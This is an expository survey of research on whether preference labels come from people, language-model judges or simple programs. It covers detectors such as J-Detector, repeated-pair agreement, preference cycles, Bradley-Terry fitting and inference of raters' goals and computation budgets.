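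### Telling people from models by their judgments

In *Who's Your Judge?*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2025) tested whether a classifier could tell human judgments from those of language models without reading written explanations. They took four datasets of human judgments and had 20 models judge the same kinds of material. Two of the datasets, HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, contain judgments of AI answers. In HelpSteer2 each answer has five scores, while in HelpSteer3 two answers are compared on a scale from −3 (the first is much better) to 3 (the second is much better).

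Their detector, J-Detector, works in four steps on HelpSteer3:

1. It takes the score that the unknown judge gave the pair.
2. It measures the two answers and calculates the differences between them. The measurements include length, variety of vocabulary, readability, sentence structure and the number of hedging words such as "possibly".
3. It adds the opinion of another language model, Qwen3-8B, which compares the answers on qualities such as correctness and verbosity. Models may share biases, so a close match with Qwen3-8B's opinion may suggest that the judge was a model.
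4. A standard classifier, such as a random forest, turns this information into a number that is higher when a language model seems more likely to be the source. If several judgments come from the same source, the detector adds up their numbers.

Adding the numbers in the last step amounts to multiplying likelihood ratios, if the classifier is well calibrated and the judgments are independent. Even a weak clue can then become useful with enough labels. Suppose people choose the longer answer 55% of the time and a model does so 65% of the time. Each choice of the longer answer multiplies the odds that the rater is the model by only 1.18, and each choice of the shorter one divides them by 1.29. If the labels do come from the model, it takes about 110 of them on average to raise those odds tenfold.

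Li and colleagues report F1 scores, which combine the share of the detector's positive results that are correct with the share of model judgments that it detects. The table shows how the score depends on the available information.

| Dataset | Change | F1 before | F1 after |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | From one judgment to 16 from the same source | 63.9% | 85.0% |
| HelpSteer3 | From the full scale to a merged scale | 72.9% | 57.7% |
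| HelpSteer2 | From separate models to a mixture of several | 99.8% | 66.9% |
| NeurIPS peer reviews | From five scores per review to one | 97.2% | 72.3% |

The second row is the most relevant to ordinary preference labels. Li and colleagues merged the three degrees of preference for each answer into one, which removed any difference in how often people and models use the stronger grades. They don't mention removing the midpoint, "about the same", so the merged scale may have kept three values. A choice between two answers with no midpoint could reveal even less about the rater.

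The near-perfect result on HelpSteer2 depends on having five scores for each answer. People and models combine these scores differently, and a pairwise label contains no such pattern. Even with five scores, detection became much harder when the judgments came from a mixture of models, because different models score differently.

Larger models were harder to detect than smaller ones from the same family, and models trained for reasoning or judging were harder to detect than standard ones. Judges that ranked higher on LMArena, a leaderboard based on people's votes between AI answers, were also harder to detect. This suggests that a judge becomes harder to tell from a person as its preferences become more like people's.

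### Cues that the detector uses and misses

J-Detector assigns a number to each judgment separately and then adds the numbers up, so it doesn't look for cycles, which involve three judgments, or near-tie reversals, which involve two. Its successes and errors therefore don't show whether these patterns distinguish people from models. The HelpSteer3 score does indicate which position won, so the classifier could in principle exploit a position bias, but Li and colleagues don't report whether it did.

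The detector relies on the pattern of scores and on how judges respond to features of the answers, such as length and style. On groups of 16 judgments, removing the text measurements and Qwen3-8B's assessment lowered the F1 score by 12.3%.

An analyst who has only the labels could not use these cues, because J-Detector also needs the answers. Li and colleagues' closest test of labels alone used RoBERTa, a small language model trained to classify groups of four judgments. These judgments were graded preferences, which carry more information than a simple choice between two answers. On HelpSteer3, RoBERTa achieved an F1 score of 50.9%, compared with 74.0% for the best version of J-Detector. Given one group from a human and one from a language model, it would have correctly identified the language model's group 64.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

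The detector also needs training examples whose source is known. When Li and colleagues gave it only 60 training examples from the peer-review dataset, it scored 64.4%, compared with at least 97% in the main experiment. An analyst with a new dataset and no verified human labels would have trouble training it.

Its cues may also have changed since 2025. The newest judge in the study was GPT-5-mini, released that August. In Norman and colleagues' tests in early 2026, the correlation between the difference in length and the judge's verdict was below 0.011 for all 21 judges. But they used only one set of instructions, and they warn that the result may not hold with other instructions.

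Bias towards style seems more persistent. *Judging the Judges* (April 2026) reports substantial style bias in four of the five judges it tested. The exception was GPT-4o, which preferred answers with formatting such as headings and bullet points 53% of the time, within three percentage points of the human rate.

A bias that people and models share is of little use for telling them apart. If people favour longer answers and new models no longer do, length remains informative. But GPT-4o favoured formatted answers almost exactly as often as people did, so choices between formatted and plain answers do little to distinguish it from a human rater.

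Li and colleagues compared people only with language models. A detector trained on those two sources has to assign any other source to one of them. If a program always picks the longer answer, the detector might classify it as a language model, even though the program follows a simple stated objective.

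## What can be inferred about the source of a set of labels

An analyst who wants to consider more than two possible sources has to work out how each one would behave on the same tests.

### Seven sources and six tests

Repeating a pair is one of the most useful tests, and *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (October 2026) reports a small one for AI answers. Ten people compared pairs of answers and judged the same pairs again three days later. They preferred the same answer both times in 68% of 75 comparisons. Agreement was 73.9% when they had first called one answer much better and 58.6% when they had called it slightly better.

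If people answer more randomly on near-ties, we would expect a difference in this direction. But the percentages come from only 46 and 29 comparisons (34 and 17 of them consistent), and chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in six. Some people may also have moved to the midpoint, "about the same", without switching sides. The overall agreement of 68% is weak evidence about the source, because a program that flips 20% of its answers at random would agree with itself just as often. The researchers then tested their models only on the "much better" labels. That is sensible if the aim is a clean training signal, but it discards the near-ties, where a person and a flipping program differ a great deal.

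Ghafouri and colleagues looked at pairs of similar prompts in two datasets of human ratings. The median annotator gave conflicting scores, at least 15 points apart, on more than half of these pairs in one dataset and about a third in the other. The prompts were not identical, though, so some of the conflicts may have been deliberate.

Different people can agree with each other about as often as one person agrees with herself. *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024) compared trained in-house annotators with annotators hired from the general public. The two groups gave the same verdict on 70% of 209 pairs and opposite verdicts on 4.5%.

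The table combines these figures with results from the earlier experiments. The first four rows describe programs with fixed settings that ignore position, so the entries follow from the programs' rules. A question mark means none of the studies discussed so far gives an answer.

| Source | Agreement on a repeated pair | Errors as the gap in value grows | Cycles | Order effect | Drift | Response time |
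|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact score | 100% | none | none | none | none | unrelated to gap |
| Exact cycling rule | 100% | no single score to measure a gap | same direction every time | none | none | unrelated to gap |
| Score with 10% of answers flipped | 82% | constant | one direction nine times as common | none | none | unrelated to gap |
| Boltzmann teacher | 50% at a tie, then rising | fall smoothly | both directions equally common | none | none | unrelated to gap |
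| One person | 68% after three days (AI answers), 87% within minutes (gambles) | fall, but some pairs are unusually hard | mostly accidental, though a few people repeat one | varies by task | more reversals over time (gambles), ? (AI answers) | slower near ties |
| Pooled people | 70% between two groups | fall, but differences in taste add to them | can favour one direction even if nobody cycles | slight lean to the second answer, cause unclear | ? | slower near ties |
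| Language-model judge | over 95% at temperature 0, as low as 70% at 1 | fall | up to about 3% of triads, direction ? | from negligible to very strong | ? | ? |

No single column distinguishes all seven sources. Perfect agreement on repeated pairs, for example, could come from an exact score, an exact cycling rule, or some language-model judges at a temperature of 0. Swapping the order of the answers would identify many of the language-model judges, and checking for cycles would distinguish the exact score from the cycling rule.

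Employers of annotators could collect some of this evidence cheaply. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) proposes showing annotators some pairs twice and basing their contracts on how often they agree with themselves. It finds that this often reveals more about an annotator's quality than comparing her labels with an expert's, especially when preferences are close to evenly split. Careful people disagree on such pairs anyway, so a mismatch with the expert is weak evidence of poor work. But the paper assumes that a committed annotator will repeat her answers nearly every time. The 68% figure makes this doubtful, at least over three days. Paying for agreement would also give people a reason to remember and repeat their first answers, which would hide the reversals an analyst is looking for.

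Drift is harder to study because few datasets let an analyst follow one rater over time. If a rater judges less reliably when she is tired, averaging her labels hides the change, just as averaging over positions hides an order effect. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* notes that preference datasets often include timestamps but don't reliably identify the rater, so an analyst may see the pooled labels change without knowing whether the raters changed their minds or new raters arrived. Averaging over many labels removes the effect of passing moods, but not of a lasting shift that affects every rater, such as strain from shared working conditions.

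### A worked example

In Tsetsos and colleagues' first experiment, people chose a over b, b over c and c over a at rates of 0.61, 0.63 and 0.62. If the three judgments are independent, the probability of each cycle is

- a over b, b over c, c over a: 0.61 × 0.63 × 0.62 = 23.8%
- b over a, c over b, a over c: 0.39 × 0.37 × 0.38 = 5.5%

The first cycle is about 4.3 times as likely as the second, whereas the Bradley-Terry model requires the two to be equally likely.

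To find out how many labels it would take to notice, compare these rates with equal scores, which give 0.5 for every pair. Each choice of a over b multiplies the likelihood ratio by 0.61/0.5, and each choice of b over a multiplies it by 0.39/0.5. The average change in the logarithm of the ratio is therefore

0.61 ln(0.61/0.5) + 0.39 ln(0.39/0.5) = 0.024.

The other two pairs add 0.034 and 0.029, for a total of 0.088 per triad. The natural logarithm of 20 is 3.0, so it takes about 34 triads, or 102 judgments, to expect a ratio of 20 against equal scores. Giving the Bradley-Terry model its best-fitting scores barely changes this number, because those scores are almost equal.

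The analyst needs to estimate the three rates from other data. If she estimates them from the same 34 triads, a rater who tosses coins will typically produce a ratio of about 4.5 against equal scores, because three adjustable rates can fit the chance variation in any sample.

Even a ratio of 20 here would be evidence only against Bradley-Terry. The rates add up to 1.86, which is below the limit of 2 in the triangle inequality, so a mixture of programs that each follow a fixed ranking without error fits them equally well. One such mixture is:

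| Share of programs | Ranking, best first | a over b | b over c | c over a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 39% | b, c, a | no | yes | yes |
| 24% | a, b, c | yes | yes | no |
| 23% | c, a, b | yes | no | yes |
| 14% | a, c, b | yes | no | no |
| Total | | 61% | 63% | 62% |

Economists use the same inequality to test random utility models, as *Revisiting consistency with random utility maximisation* notes. The test doesn't depend on who or what made the choices, and *Benchmarking Large Language Model Rationality Using Measurement Axioms* defines the mixture model for people, animals and language models.

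If a different source judges each pair, no number of labels will distinguish this mixture from a single rater who chooses independently at the three rates, because the likelihood ratio stays at 1. The two hypotheses make different predictions when one source judges all three pairs. The table also includes two noisier mixtures that fit the rates: programs that flip 10% of their answers, and Boltzmann teachers with different rewards.

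| Source of all three judgments | Favoured cycle | Reverse cycle | No cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rater who chooses independently at the three rates | 23.8% | 5.5% | 70.7% |
| A program from the error-free mixture | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| A program that flips 10% of its answers | 7.7% | 1.3% | 91.0% |
| A Boltzmann teacher from a mixed group | 0.5% | 0.5% | 98.9% |

A single cycle rules out the error-free mixture. Nine triads in a row without a cycle favour it over the independent rater by a likelihood ratio of about 23. Programs that flip some answers are harder to exclude, but they can flip at most 14% of answers and still match the rates, so they would produce cycles in at most 12% of triads. Distinguishing programs that flip 10% of answers from the independent rater with a likelihood ratio of 20 would take about 18 to 24 triads.

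Asking one source for all three judgments works only if its ranking stays the same while it answers. A program that drew a new ranking before every judgment would produce the same cycles as the independent rater. The true-and-error model avoids this problem by assuming that preferences don't change over short periods, as *Testing the Generalizability of the Priority Heuristic to Two-Stage Decision Making Tasks* notes. An analyst should therefore ask for the three judgments close together, with other pairs in between.

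She can also pool many sources safely if she keeps each source's answers together, as *Toward the cognitive modeling of dynamic decision making* points out for the true-and-error model. In the example, the averages for the three pairs suggest a cycle, but counting each program's whole pattern of answers would show that all four programs answered transitively.

### What training keeps and discards

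Someone who has only a trained reward model, and no longer has the labels, can infer less. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, work out what a Bradley-Terry model learns from labels that break its assumptions. If raters choose a over b with probability p and the model predicts q, the mismatch on that pair is

p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

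This is the measure of average evidence used in the worked example, where q was 0.5. Training finds the scores that minimize the average mismatch, weighting each pair by how often it appears in the data.

With equal numbers of labels for the three pairs in the example, the best-fitting scores put b above a and c by 0.04. The model then predicts rates of 49%, 51% and 50%, while the raters' rates were 61%, 63% and 62%. The cycle is absent from the predictions, which make the three answers look almost equal in quality.

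The result also depends on which pairs the developer chose to compare. If the data contained hardly any comparisons of c with a, the model would fit the other two rates closely and, by the product rule, predict that a beats c 73% of the time, although the raters chose a over c only 38% of the time. An analyst who had only the reward model could mistake the effect of this gap in the data for a clear preference.

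A Bradley-Terry model can also fit perfectly when no one judged the answers. Pukdee and colleagues prove that it fits whenever the preferred answers come from one source and the rejected answers come independently from another. Suppose a good generator produces answers a, b and c 50%, 30% and 20% of the time, and a bad one produces them 20%, 30% and 50% of the time. If a script always marks the good generator's answer as preferred, a comparison has a preferred to b with probability 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15, and b preferred to a with probability 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06. So a wins 71% of the comparisons between them, as the model predicts for weights of 2.5 and 1. Each answer's weight is the good generator's rate of producing it divided by the bad generator's rate. The script is deterministic, so the variation in which answer wins comes from the generators.

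Training a language model directly on the labels does not by itself preserve cycles in them. Direct preference optimization still relies on the Bradley-Terry model, which represents the preference between two answers as a difference in scores, so it cannot express a cycle either. To express one, a method has to represent preferences in some other way.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, describe several ways to do this. A model can read both answers at once and predict the winner, but ranking K answers then takes a number of comparisons that grows with K². Their own model gives each answer a score r and a vector v, a short list of numbers, and calculates the log-odds of preferring answer i to answer j as

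r(i) − r(j) + v(i)ᵀ W v(j).

The matrix W is skew-symmetric, so swapping the two answers reverses the sign of the last term. If the vectors for a, b and c are 120 degrees apart, this term can favour a over b, b over c and c over a by the same amount.

The log-odds for the three rates in the example are 0.45, 0.53 and 0.49. They split almost exactly into a score that puts b ahead by 0.04 and a cyclic term of 0.49 on every pair. The Bradley-Terry model kept the score and discarded the cyclic term, which is more than ten times as large.

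The cyclic term can also change what a language model learns to write. A model that only maximizes the fitted Bradley-Terry score will always give answer b, although raters prefer a to b 61% of the time. Some newer methods instead look for a Nash equilibrium, a mix of answers that no rival answer beats more than half the time. In this example, the equilibrium is to give a 36% of the time, b 33% and c 31%.

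Huang and colleagues report that their model consistently outperformed both Bradley-Terry and a purely vector-based model on RewardBench 2, a test of reward models, with a gain of 1.23% in one case. This is weak evidence that the training labels contained real cycles, because a more flexible model can score higher for other reasons. Even a large cyclic term would not identify its source, because the mixture of four programs and the single cycling rater produce the same rates. A model trained without rater identities will therefore learn the same cyclic term from both.

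### Why behaviour alone cannot separate goals from limits

More labels do not solve the problem that Armstrong and Mindermann identified, in which different combinations of goals and planning produce the same behaviour. Take a rater who always picks a over b, b over c and c over a. Any of these accounts fits her choices perfectly:

- She doesn't care about the answers and follows a fixed habit.
- She is rewarded for making exactly these choices and maximizes her reward.
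- She is penalized for making exactly these choices and minimizes her reward.

The proof uses accounts of this kind because they have short descriptions. Once a computer program contains the behaviour itself, adding a habit, a reward or a penalty takes only a few more instructions. These accounts will therefore rank near the top when simpler explanations are preferred. Preferring simplicity also can't distinguish a realistic account from one in which the person wants the opposite and always plans to fail.

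The proof assumes a reasonable programming language, since an artificial one could make any chosen account look simple. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that realistic accounts of people are more complex than the absurd ones, partly because a realistic account has to specify the size of each bias. For example, an irrelevant number can sway what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine, and the account would have to include both effects.

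The source of a set of labels is hard to infer if the rater could be maximizing a reward for each particular choice. Such an objective could be a table with an entry for every pair, so it could reproduce any consistent set of choices, including all of a person's biases. Like the bounded-rater hypothesis, the hypothesis that "a program applied an objective" therefore predicts nothing until the analyst restricts it, for instance to a single score or to fixed weights on a few attributes.

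People attribute goals and mistakes to each other, and often agree about them. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions, which they call *normative assumptions*, about what people want and what counts as roughly rational, and that people did not learn these from behaviour alone. An analyst who adds normative assumptions of her own can make progress, but her conclusions will depend on them.

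### Inferring a computation budget

*Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (Jacob, Gupta and Andreas, 2023) shows how much such assumptions can achieve. It starts from a weakness of the Boltzmann model, in which the probability of an action depends on its value but not on how much work it takes to find that value.

One example is an agent in a maze with an orange star and a blue star. When both are easy to find, the agent goes to the orange one, which suggests that it prefers orange. When the route to the orange star is harder to work out, it goes to the blue one, although the rewards haven't changed. A limit on how far ahead the agent searches explains both choices.

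The method assumes that everyone uses a known algorithm that can stop at any point and still give an answer. The budget β is now the number of steps before it stops. For each possible budget, the method calculates the probability of the observed action, and then it averages over budgets:

P(action) = sum over β of P(β for this agent) × P(action, given the reward and β).

It then searches for the reward and the distribution of budgets that best explain all the actions. The algorithm's work at step 20 includes its work at every earlier step, so trying all 20 budgets takes no longer than running the largest.

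Jacob and colleagues first tested this on simulated agents that looked 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 steps ahead in a maze with five exits. The method recovered these budgets almost perfectly and predicted 44% of the agents' next actions, compared with 20% for a Boltzmann model, whose estimates of β did not differ significantly between the five agents. These were ideal conditions, because the researchers generated the data with the same algorithm that the method assumes.

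They also applied the method to people playing chess and to a game in which one player describes a colour so that another can pick it out. It predicted behaviour at least as well as the Boltzmann model, and the inferred budgets correlated with measures of skill and difficulty. These correlations suggest that the budgets measure something real about the players, but they don't establish that people use the assumed algorithm, because a better player could get a higher estimate for other reasons.

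A test for a bounded rater using pairwise labels would need pairs that have the same gap in value but take different amounts of work to judge. For example, each pair might contain two pieces of code that differ only by one serious bug, which is near the top in one pair and 300 lines down in the other. A rater who spots the first bug but chooses at random on the second pair probably stopped reading or lost track. An exact program that tests both pieces of code would choose correctly for both pairs.

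The method lets budgets differ between agents but assumes that they share a reward function. This is reasonable for chess, where all players want to win, but people who compare AI-written essays or jokes may want different things, so a difference in taste could look like a difference in effort. Tasks with a known right answer, such as finding a bug, would avoid this problem.

A limited budget also doesn't show that the rater is a person. A language-model judge that answers without reasoning may miss the same bug as a human rater, and so would a program instructed to read only the first 100 lines. The method could assign all three the same budget, although the program's limit is part of its stated objective.

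### When the model of the rater is wrong

Wrong assumptions about the rater can be harmless. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call a model robust to a mistake if the learner still infers a reward equivalent to the true one. Two rewards can be equivalent if they rank all policies in the same order. A mistaken β preserves this order. If the true β is 1 and the learner assumes 2, the learner halves every reward, which doesn't change the ranking.

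Ignoring occasional random choices can cause larger errors. Suppose a rater follows the Bradley-Terry model but chooses at random 10% of the time, and a learner assumes that she always follows the model. Each answer is compared only with the same baseline, which scores 0.

| True score | Rate at which it beats the baseline | Score the learner infers |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 88.2% | 2.0 |
| 6 | 94.8% | 2.9 |

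The learner ranks both answers correctly but compresses the larger score much more. A system that produces the best answer half the time and the baseline otherwise has a true average score of 3, which is better than a system that always produces the answer worth 2.5. On the inferred scores, the first system averages only 1.45 and the second averages 2.0, so the learner would choose the worse system.

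Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that an arbitrarily small mistake about a person's behaviour can lead to a squared error in the inferred reward of more than half the maximum possible. Their construction alters the person's behaviour at exactly the actions the learner happens to observe, out of a continuous range, so it doesn't carry over directly to labels with only two possible answers. They also consider it unlikely in practice.

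They also prove a more hopeful result, that if the logarithm of the probability of each action curves downwards strongly enough as the reward parameters change, the expected squared error in those parameters is at most a constant times the average mismatch between the true and assumed behaviour. A more accurate model of people therefore gives a tighter bound on the error. In simulations and with human players of a spacecraft-landing game, small mistakes in the model did not lead to large errors in the reward. But the bound does not cover the rater in the table above, because her random answers keep the probability of a wrong choice at 5% or more, which violates the curvature condition.

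A rater's limits can even help the learner, provided the learner models them correctly. In *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021), simulated people with various biases acted in small artificial environments, and a learner tried to infer which of 64 possible reward functions they had. Treating a biased person as merely noisy could leave the learner worse off than ignoring the behaviour. With the right model, all but one type of bias could, at the right strength, make the behaviour more informative than perfectly rational behaviour.

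A bounded person's behaviour can reveal preferences that a rational person's would not. In one driving example, a rational driver merges the same way whether or not she likes high speeds, but a short-sighted driver starts to overtake if she likes speed and stays in her lane if she doesn't. Similarly, a program that compares answers using an exact score picks the better one every time, whether the gap is 0.1 or 10. A noisy rater sometimes picks the worse one, and how often she does so shows roughly how large the gap is.

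Chan and colleagues find that a learner given the type of bias but not its exact strength can do better than one that assumes only noise. But their simulated people had one known bias at a time. Real raters may combine several, and Armstrong and Mindermann's argument applies to choosing which biases to include.

### Whether anyone has tested a trained system

There seems to be no published study of whether a system trained on preference labels can distinguish labels produced by a bounded rater from those produced by a stated objective. Skalse and Abate cite work by Orsini and colleagues (2021) that found observable differences between human data and data simulated with the standard models of choice. This suggests that data can contain information about its source, at least in records of behaviour.

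The closest test is still the one by Li and colleagues, whose detector distinguishes people from language models with varying success. They trained it for that purpose, so it provides little evidence about what a reward model or chatbot learns incidentally. A detector they built by prompting an existing language model, Qwen3-8B, did no better than chance on either set of judgments of AI answers. It might have done better with examples of each source, and larger models might also do better.

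Researchers could test this directly by training copies of one model on labels for the same pairs, each copy with a different source: an exact score, a flipping program, a Boltzmann teacher, an exact cycling rule or an individual person. The noisy sources should have the same overall error rate, or the model could tell them apart by the amount of noise alone. Researchers would then check whether the trained copies could identify their own source, and whether a simple classifier could identify it from the raw labels. If the classifier succeeded and the copies failed, the labels would contain the evidence, but training would have discarded it or left the model unable to use it. Giving some copies the rater's identity and the order of the judgments would show how much of the loss comes from omitting that information.
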